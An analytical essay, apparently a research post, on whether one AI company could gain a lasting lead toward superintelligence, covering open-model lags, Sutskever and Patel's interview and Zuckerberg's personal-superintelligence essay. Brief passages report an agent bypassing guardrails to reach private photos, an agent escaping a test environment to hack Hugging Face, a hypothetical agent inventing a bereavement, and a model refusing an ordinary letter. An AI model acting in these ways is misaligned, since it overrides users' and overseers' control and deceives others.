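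Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the conclusions, though Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of them. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

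If he is right that rivals could speed up by reading the explanation, they can copy the method, and Anthropic's advantage depends partly on keeping it secret. Rivals may also have found the method already. METR studied only one company, and OpenAI is using AI in its own research too. If every leading firm doubled its pace, the world would reach superintelligence sooner, but no firm would gain on the others. A follower would reach the leader's current level in half the time.

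### How far behind the followers are

If one company were already pulling away from the others, its lead should be growing. Researchers usually measure that lead by how long a follower takes to match what the leading model could do. They have tracked this lag most closely for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Past lags were similar. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1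 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, on the group's general index, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. It reports a longer lag on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs. The lag was also longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

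Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February, but on longer exercises it only matched one from November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of task that AI can complete.

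| Source | What it measures | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
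| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Open models have generally stayed about three or four months behind closed ones for more than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the leader already pulling ahead. In cybersecurity, AISI found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open models. But the AI research newsletter Interconnects suggests that a popular index may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because an average can hide one very weak result. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is tied to a particular period, so no fixed set of tests can measure the gap fairly over several years.

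Extrapolating these trends is also risky. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would have closed a 4.4-month gap in about 11 months and then taken the lead. By November, though, Tom's Hardware was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

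The lag of open models is only an upper limit on how far ahead the leading company is, because its closest rivals also sell closed models. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind with 166 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That put it eight points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but Anthropic had needed only a little over two months to get from 166 to 174. On another index, Mowshowitz found the leading models tied at 62 when Fable 5.2 ran below its most expensive setting. The company in front in late 2026 was therefore probably weeks ahead of its nearest rival, at least in released models.

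### How ideas spread

These lags are surprisingly short given how much the companies differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of the computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or using the leader's models.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies invent faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to find efficient methods, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

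Copying is easier because researchers talk to one another and change employers, and once a product succeeds, everyone else knows it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies had their own reasoning models within months, some of them with several times less computing power. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. That alone could explain a lag like the one Raschka measured.

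Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, which probably does not make up for having a tenth as much.

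All of this supports Hanson's view, since advances have leaked quickly. But companies and governments can slow the leaks, and they began to do so in several ways in 2026.

The simplest way for a company to protect its lead is not to release its best models. METR learned of three internal Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and rivals may not know what it can do. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If Anthropic's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, an open model that looks three months behind could be six months behind. The followers may have private models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

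Chip rules widen the gap between countries. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese companies had made up part of the difference by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The American government has tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and AI companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which leaves less to copy. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models lag by three to six months and that limits on distillation could extend this to about nine.

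Chip rules and limits on distillation do little to separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three have enormous amounts of computing power, and none of them needs to distil another's model to stay close. One company could pull ahead of the other two only with something they lack, such as a secret method or an AI that is better at research. Epoch AI treats AI that does research as the main uncertainty. Companies with the most computing power can run the most copies of the best AI researchers, so their research could speed up more than their rivals' even if nobody's share of the chips changes.

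### What a three-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how capability grows. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the leader could manage tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, the follower could manage 15-hour tasks. Customers would notice the difference, but it would hardly give the leader power over its rivals. With a lead of six to seven months, as in cybersecurity, the leader could complete tasks 3.2 to 3.9 times as long.

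If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's never changes. If research speeds itself up, the same three-month lag can become a much larger advantage. A simple model makes capability proportional to 1/(time left), where the time left is counted to the date when the formula would give an infinite result. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the formula may describe growth well enough until progress reaches some limit. The follower is on the same path three months later, so it always has three more months left than the leader.

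| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Ratio of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 |

With a year left, the follower is closer to the leader than it would be under steady doubling. The ratio between them passes 1.8 only when the leader has less than four months left. A small gap today is therefore poor evidence that no company will ever pull away, because the gap would look small under both kinds of growth until shortly before the end.

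The exact ratio depends on the formula. In the earlier model with r = 2, capability grows as one over the square of the time left, so the ratio would be about 1.6 with a year left and 16 with a month left.

The calculation also assumes that both companies speed up equally. Suppose one company starts three months ahead, with both doubling every 3.6 months, and then only the leader halves its doubling time. After a year, the leader has doubled 6.7 times and the follower 3.3 times, and the ratio between them has grown from 1.8 to 18.

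scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking lags. A year into this example, the follower is where the leader was 7.5 months ago, a backward-looking lag, but will need 15 months at its own pace to reach the leader's present level, a forward-looking lag. Almost all published lags are backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast. When only the leader is accelerating, backward-looking lags make its rivals seem closer than they are.

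None of this makes a lead permanent. In the table, the follower is always three months behind, however large the ratio becomes. If the software reaches a limit, the leader stops there and the follower arrives three months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those months either to gain something its rivals couldn't copy, such as most of the world's chips or customers, or to stop them from continuing.

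The leading company might also choose not to race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. A leader that slows down alone loses a month of its lead for every month it waits.

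### One learner in every job

The second mechanism does not require AI to do AI research, and it might gain a company customers that rivals could not win back. Patel described it to Sutskever in their November 2025 interview. In his scenario, a company has a model that learns on the job as well as a person does, and it deploys copies in every occupation, where each learns its own job. The company then combines what the copies have learned in one model, which people can't do with their minds. That model could do every job in the economy, and Patel thought it would in effect be superintelligent even if its learning algorithm never improved.

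Even if a company could merge what the copies learn, which could be hard, an early start would not be enough to keep it ahead. Suppose each doubling of a model's total experience removes a fifth of its mistakes, and one company starts a year before another but both then gain experience at the same rate. At the end of the second company's first year, the leader has twice as much experience and makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes. Eight years later, the leader has ten years of experience against nine and makes only 3 per cent fewer mistakes.

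If the leader instead keeps ten times as many copies at work, it continues to make about half as many mistakes. The mechanism therefore depends on customers moving to the best model and staying with it, which many have not done so far. Eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights, according to Mozilla's figures in Tom's Hardware. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it. But the figures show that a cheaper model can win a lot of work while several months behind.

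Sutskever expected competition to continue even with human-like learners. He told Patel that in the past, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar and prices fell. A company that released a human-like learner would not reveal how it worked, but everyone else would learn that it was possible and start looking for a way to build one. He then expected firms to specialise, as competitors do in markets and in evolution. One company's AI might become excellent at some complicated area of business and another's at litigation. A third company could learn litigation too, but it would need a huge amount of computing and experience to reach a level another company had already reached.

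Patel objected that this assumes many companies get the learner at about the same time, so that each can start in a different field. If one company got it first, it could put a copy into every job and leave no field for the others. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his "strong intuition" was that things would not go that way, and that practice would differ from theory.

He gave no further reason, but the measured lags provide part of one. Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes productive after about six months. If AI learned jobs at that speed, a rival three months behind would deploy its own learners before the leader's had finished learning their jobs. If AI learned ten times as fast, the leader's copies would be productive in about 18 days, and a three-month lead would give the leader time to become established in many occupations. Patel's argument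 is therefore stronger the faster AI learns, while Sutskever's depends on jobs that take a long time to learn or customers who are slow to change suppliers. Hospitals, courts and banks are slow to change, but software companies often aren't.

The high cost of learning a field protects a specialist from newcomers, but a company that can afford to learn every field gets the same protection in all of them. Specialisation would be more likely if no company had enough computing power to do that. Sutskever also said that models from different companies are alike because pre-training uses much the same data, and that they begin to differ in reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that companies can specialise, but it doesn't show that they will have to.

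### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest test of whether superintelligence makes sense as one company's goal, because the company was founded solely to build it. By late August 2026, it had raised $7 billion but had not released a model that outsiders could compare with other companies' models.

The company cannot win by outspending its rivals. At the time of the interview it had raised $3 billion, and Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, even $7 billion would last little more than a year. Sutskever replied that the gap in computing for research is smaller than it looks, because other companies use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

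Sutskever also argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design behind most language models, used no more than 64. Patel pointed out that other researchers adopted the transformer only as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, and asked how Sutskever's company would know which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever was confident that the company had enough computing power to prove an idea to itself and everyone else. But he accepted that more computing power helps to build the best system, especially when all the companies use the same approach.

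This means the company could plausibly get there first, but it is much less plausible that it would stay ahead. It could discover how to make AI learn as reliably as people do, which Sutskever thinks current methods will not achieve. But once rivals knew it was possible, they could look for the method with far more researchers and chips. They might also hire people who already knew it. Meta tried to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder then left for Meta.

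The original plan to go straight to superintelligence would allow secrecy, which would protect the discovery for longer. But without customers, the company's model could not learn from jobs throughout the economy, which is the advantage Patel described. The company would have to rely on self-improvement, for which it has fewer chips than its rivals. If it released the model, the learning could start, but everyone else would then know what to look for. Sutskever said that even the direct plan would involve a gradual release. He described the company's role as "a voice and a participant", a goal it could achieve without being the only one to succeed.

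## Whether a personal system for each person is a different goal

Sutskever would be content for his company to be one participant among several, while Mark Zuckerberg thinks a good outcome needs billions of participants. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he rejects the idea of one superintelligence for all humanity and proposes giving each person their own. If he is right, companies that want a single system have chosen the wrong goal.

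### The argument from conflicting values

Zuckerberg's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People have different values and would make different trade-offs on important issues.
2. No technology can align with opposing values and interests all at once.
3. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values, so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone.
4. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, which leads to good outcomes.
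5. Superintelligence should therefore go to as many individuals as possible.

He denies that a single superintelligence could be benevolent, but he doesn't deny that one could exist, and later in the essay he describes how one might arise.

In Meta's letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg also promised everyone a personal superintelligence, but he didn't mention conflicting values or people checking one another. He complained instead that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole, and he promised to be careful about which models Meta made open. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, thought that the letter said almost nothing in 616 words and that "superintelligence" was a new name for AGI. By late July 2026, Zuckerberg was writing in the Wall Street Journal that balance of power is the foundation of safety, according to the Washington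 Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta had therefore chosen its goal about a year before it published this argument for it, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not evidence against it.

### One system for people who disagree

One system can treat different people differently. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is designed to do this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

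Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages that kind of refusal. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what people "really" want undermines their agency. The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

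Some conflicts remain. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. OpenAI has settled this conflict in the airline's favour, so ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality very broadly. But OpenAI still has to make some moral judgments, and so does Meta, which trained its latest models to refuse harmful requests, according to its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

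Conflicts are harder to avoid when people have to share one outcome, as when three neighbours disagree about what to build on a plot of land.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Clinic | Housing |
| Ben | Clinic | Housing | Park |
| Carla | Housing | Park | Clinic |

Two of the three prefer a park to a clinic, two prefer a clinic to housing, and two prefer housing to a park. Whatever they build, a majority would have preferred something else. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: the rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person always decide.

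Arrow's theorem supports Zuckerberg's second step but not his solution. Even if each neighbour had a superintelligent agent, the plot would still have room for only one of the three, however well the agents argued.

A single arbiter could do better if it knew how strongly people felt. Another economist, John Harsanyi, showed in 1955 that if everyone, including the arbiter, makes consistent choices about risks, and the arbiter is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, the arbiter must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's satisfaction. Someone has to choose the weights, and comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is hard. But an arbiter that gave everyone equal weight could rule against Ana without being hostile to her, just as a fair judge disappoints somebody in most cases. A single system could therefore be benevolent in principle if that means giving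 everyone's interests fair weight, though no arrangement can give everyone what they want when people disagree.

Zuckerberg's better argument is political. An arbiter with no rival would be hard to remove if its weights were wrong or its owner changed them, and he points out that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not gone well in the past. This is a good reason to want checks on a powerful system, but giving everyone a personal superintelligence is only one possible check. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly suggests others, such as independent audits and legal liability for harm, and notes that most of them would constrain Meta.

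### When both sides have an agent

In Zuckerberg's hypothetical example, the only person with a superintelligent lawyer wins in court even when that person is wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than today. Daly, a software consultant, replies that both sides could file large numbers of motions and demands for documents, which would make the case more expensive without changing who wins.

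A simple model shows how this could happen. Two people dispute $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending on computing for their AI lawyers. Each does best by spending $25,000 if the other does the same. Together they then spend half the disputed sum, and each still has an even chance of winning. If one of them can afford only $5,000, the other does best by spending about $17,400 and wins 78 per cent of the time.

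The model leaves out the merits of the case, which real judges consider. It also assumes that more computing power always makes a better lawyer. If an agent with little computing power found every good argument, one with more would have little to add, and Zuckerberg would be right. That may well happen in routine disputes.

So far, money buys a better agent. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in September 2026. Indulgexpress' *Meta introduces Muse* reports that it is free up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) a week, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Subscribers will also be the first to get Muse running on Muse Wonder, one of the more capable models Meta introduced in October. Zuckerberg proposes to auction extra computing so that it goes to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Daly points out that an auction gives it to whoever pays most. A company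 willing to pay $200 for a slightly better advertisement would outbid a tenant who had $20 to fight an eviction.

Zuckerberg's second example is cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would find and fix the flaws first. But attackers can choose their target, while defenders have to protect everything. If an organisation has 1,000 systems and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being fixed in time, the chance that all are safe is only 37 per cent. Defenders have an advantage too, since they can install a fix everywhere once somebody has found it. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most code verifiably secure, in which case wide access would favour defence.

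Until then, he wants defenders to have more computing and sometimes better models than attackers. He also proposes that companies give the government early versions of models still in training, so it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. These precautions are sensible, but they work by giving some people better access to AI than others.

The argument is weakest for biology, because nobody can update human bodies the way they update software. Zuckerberg proposes controls on dangerous materials, faster approval of treatments, and a change of strategy if harmful examples appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that these measures don't address a harm that people can't learn from gradually, such as an engineered pandemic. (Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) If one attack could kill millions before anyone produced a vaccine, giving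 every potential victim the same tools as the attacker wouldn't restore the balance between attack and defense.

### Adoption as evidence of alignment

Zuckerberg defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment to individuals' interests must have been solved.

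Daly answers that billions of people used Facebook, and that "adoption only proves adoption". How strongly adoption suggests that an agent is trustworthy depends on whether users can spot a bad one. Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy, and people adopt 90 per cent of those. If people notice the bad agents and adopt only 10 per cent of them, 90 per cent of adopted agents are trustworthy. If the faults are hard to see and people adopt 80 per cent of the bad agents, only 53 per cent of adopted agents are trustworthy.

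People will notice when an agent books the wrong flight, but they are much less likely to notice if it slightly favors shops that pay its maker. Zuckerberg has said that Meta might take a small cut of purchases made through Muse. Users may also be happy with an agent that harms someone else. If ChatGPT did make up a bereavement to get the airline's fee waived, its user would save $150 and have no reason to switch agents.

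Muse shows that people can adopt an agent quickly without knowing much about its faults. Indulgexpress reports that testers at Meta had seen it bypass its guardrails to reach private photos. NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026) reports that by late September it was first in the American App Store and had "millions" of users. Meta may have fixed the fault before the launch, but most of those users could not check. Wide use helps expose problems, and Meta offers up to $300,000 to researchers who find security flaws. Wide use is also decent evidence that an agent is useful and that its obvious faults are tolerable, but it is weak evidence about faults that are hidden, affect other people or appear only in more capable systems.

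### One provider behind billions of agents

Muse is a personal agent, but it runs on Meta's computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual machine for each user, which keeps one person's data away from everyone else's agent. Another agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the user would hold the encryption key. That would stop Meta from reading the user's data, but Meta would still choose the model, update it and set its limits.

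Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted AI to be widely distributed, supports Zuckerberg's stated goal but not his plan. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he argues that a balance of power among a system's users differs from a balance of power over the system. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this point, saying that the balance would be better if several leading companies had models with different values. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases. Daly notes that Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect those directors.

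Other companies also limit what an agent can do for its user. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, so Muse users have to shop there themselves.

The plan also needs enormous data centres. Meta trained its October models at Prometheus, which is designed to use about a gigawatt of power. If Meta shared a gigawatt equally among a billion people, each would get one watt, less than most light bulbs use. People wouldn't all need their share at once, but Zuckerberg promises agents that work around the clock. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* puts Meta's capital budget for 2026 at roughly $145 billion. Advertising pays for most of this, although PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the essay leaves it out. Very few companies could afford to supply personal agents on this scale,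 so power over the agents would probably be concentrated even if many people used them.

### The system that outgrows everyone else

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. Its effective computing power could then exceed everyone else's combined, and it could become the single superintelligence he fears.

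It would not need much hardware. If the system has a share f of the world's computing and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else, it exceeds the rest combined when:

f × m > 1 − f

This simplifies to f > 1/(1 + m). If m is 100, a share of about 1 per cent is enough.

He considers the possibility that several companies develop self-improving systems at about the same time and that these systems check one another, but he doesn't think people can rely on them to be benevolent. He proposes that Meta, other leading AI companies and cloud providers build enough computing capacity to use what they need for self-improvement to stay competitive, while devoting the large majority to people's own goals.

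Suppose companies put 20 per cent of their computing into self-improvement and 80 per cent into personal agents. If only the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient, they have 96 per cent of the effective computing (2,000 parts out of 2,080). If the personal agents get the same improvement immediately, their share stays at 80 per cent. The plan therefore depends on how quickly companies pass on these improvements. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course would be for companies to keep powerful models to themselves, but a company that discovered a hundredfold improvement would have a very strong reason to delay sharing it.

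Daly thinks this answer recreates the problem, since a few companies would own overwhelming computing power to stop anyone else from having it. Zuckerberg also accepts that a self-improving AI would be pursuing its own goals. He doesn't consider this harmful in itself as long as people keep more power overall. He wants companies to monitor such systems and coordinate if they see signs of danger, but by then it might be too late to coordinate.

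### When the person only approves

Even if the balance held, people might take little part in it. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever considered a world in which every person has an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for their interests in politics and sends a short report, which the owner reads and says, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever called this precarious because the person is "no longer a participant".

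Zuckerberg's argument depends on people checking one another. In the world Sutskever describes, agents would do the checking, and people would have to trust reports they might not understand. Muse asks for permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and keeps a record of its actions. This gives users real control when there are only a few decisions a day. If an agent made thousands, a user who reviewed each one would lose out to users who didn't, just as companies that keep slow human managers may lose out to companies that don't.

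Sutskever's solution, which he said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through an advanced brain implant, so that they understand whatever their AI understands. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the most powerful systems. Zuckerberg proposes no such cap and warns that delaying American models by even a month could be risky.

### Reactions and releases

The essay drew more suspicion than support. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause on advanced AI. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter than people, given that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. His question applies to billions of superintelligent agents as much as to one.

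One of those incidents, at the AI company Hugging Face, supports both sides. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face used widely available open models to fix its vulnerabilities. But Platformer reports that the attack came from an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be confined to a test environment. Open models helped the victim, as he would expect, but no person had ordered the attack, so a balance of power among people would not have prevented it.

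Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Meta has kept its promise to release some open models. It published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay and said that a version of the larger Muse Spark would follow in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That version followed a little over nine weeks later. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it came out on 15 October, has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta had introduced a better model, Muse Wonder, through its own services three days earlier.

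Open weights come much closer to Zuckerberg's ideal than Muse does. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need Meta's permission, and Meta can't change the model or see what it does. The owner has to pay for the computers, though, and can't match the computing power of a data centre.

### The same models, shared out differently

If personal superintelligence were a different technical target, models built for other purposes should be bad at it. Meta has its own test, the Personal Superintelligence Index. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives four models' scores on it.

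| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 55.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 54.5 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 54.3 |

On a test that Meta designed to measure what makes a model useful as a personal agent, Meta's larger model leads, but its rivals' general models score within five points of it and slightly above Meta's smaller model. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, says that other companies have concentrated on coding agents, according to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*. If he is right, most of what makes a good personal agent seems to come from general ability.

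A personal agent gives Meta some engineering problems of its own, because it has to remember one user's life for months, keep the user's secrets from Meta and cost little enough to give away. But solving these problems means improving a general model and the way Meta runs it. Muse Wonder also handles law, finance, health and programming, the same kinds of work other companies want their models to do. Zuckerberg hasn't made the goal easier to recognise either. Daly counted more than fifty uses of "superintelligence" in the essay and no definition.

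Meta is therefore aiming at much the same technology as its rivals, with a different policy about who directs it. That policy changes what counts as success, because Meta needs models near the frontier, but a balance of power would fail if any company, including Meta, got far ahead. Meta could abandon the policy without building a different model, by raising prices, tightening limits or keeping its next model to itself, though it couldn't take back the copies of Muse Spark that people have already downloaded.

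## How forecasts depend on the goal they assume

Nobody can check a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive without knowing what would count as superintelligence. Forecasts of human-level AI and beyond range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### Dates for three different targets

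On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the system he had in mind was 5 to 20 years away.

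| Forecaster | What has to exist | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with every human cognitive ability, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result | 2030 to 2045 |

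Legg's target is the easiest, which helps explain his early date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, to take another three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something very similar to full AGI in 2028 or 2029, so he is more optimistic than Legg about comparable targets.

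Hassabis and Sutskever also disagree about more than definitions. Hassabis has named continual learning as one of the problems researchers still have to solve, so his AGI seems to need much of what Sutskever is looking for. Sutskever expects current methods to stall before they achieve it. But his forecast is a year older than the other two, and he may have changed his mind.

Hassabis has moved his AGI forecast earlier, from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May 2026. Some of the change could come from a less demanding definition of AGI. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes a January interview in which Hassabis said that an AGI would also need physical intelligence, and that robotics was still a long way off. If Hassabis no longer counts good robots as a requirement, an earlier date makes sense even without faster progress. Tom's Guide reports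 that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Marcus shares the January definition and thinks nobody will meet it this decade.

Legg's forecast has been steadier. In 2024 he gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still comfortable with that in September 2026, when he also thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. Under his proposed test, a system would have to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weakness. A company could therefore build a minimal AGI in December 2027, in time for Legg's forecast, and not confirm it until well into 2028.

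A forecast can also depend on whether the goal is to build AGI or to deploy it. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*, Legg said in 2024 that AGI might exist within a few years but that practical deployment was decades away, partly because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature. A reader who saw only one of these forecasts could misjudge how optimistic he was.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

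Forecasts from expert surveys also depend on the goal specified. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. When another question asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2116.

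Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because the instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would do it. Participants probably pictured something harder when they read about occupations than when they read about tasks. The forecasts had also changed a lot in a year. In the 2022 survey, they were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 forecasts are now old, but the gap between them is a reason to read the exact question before quoting any expert median.

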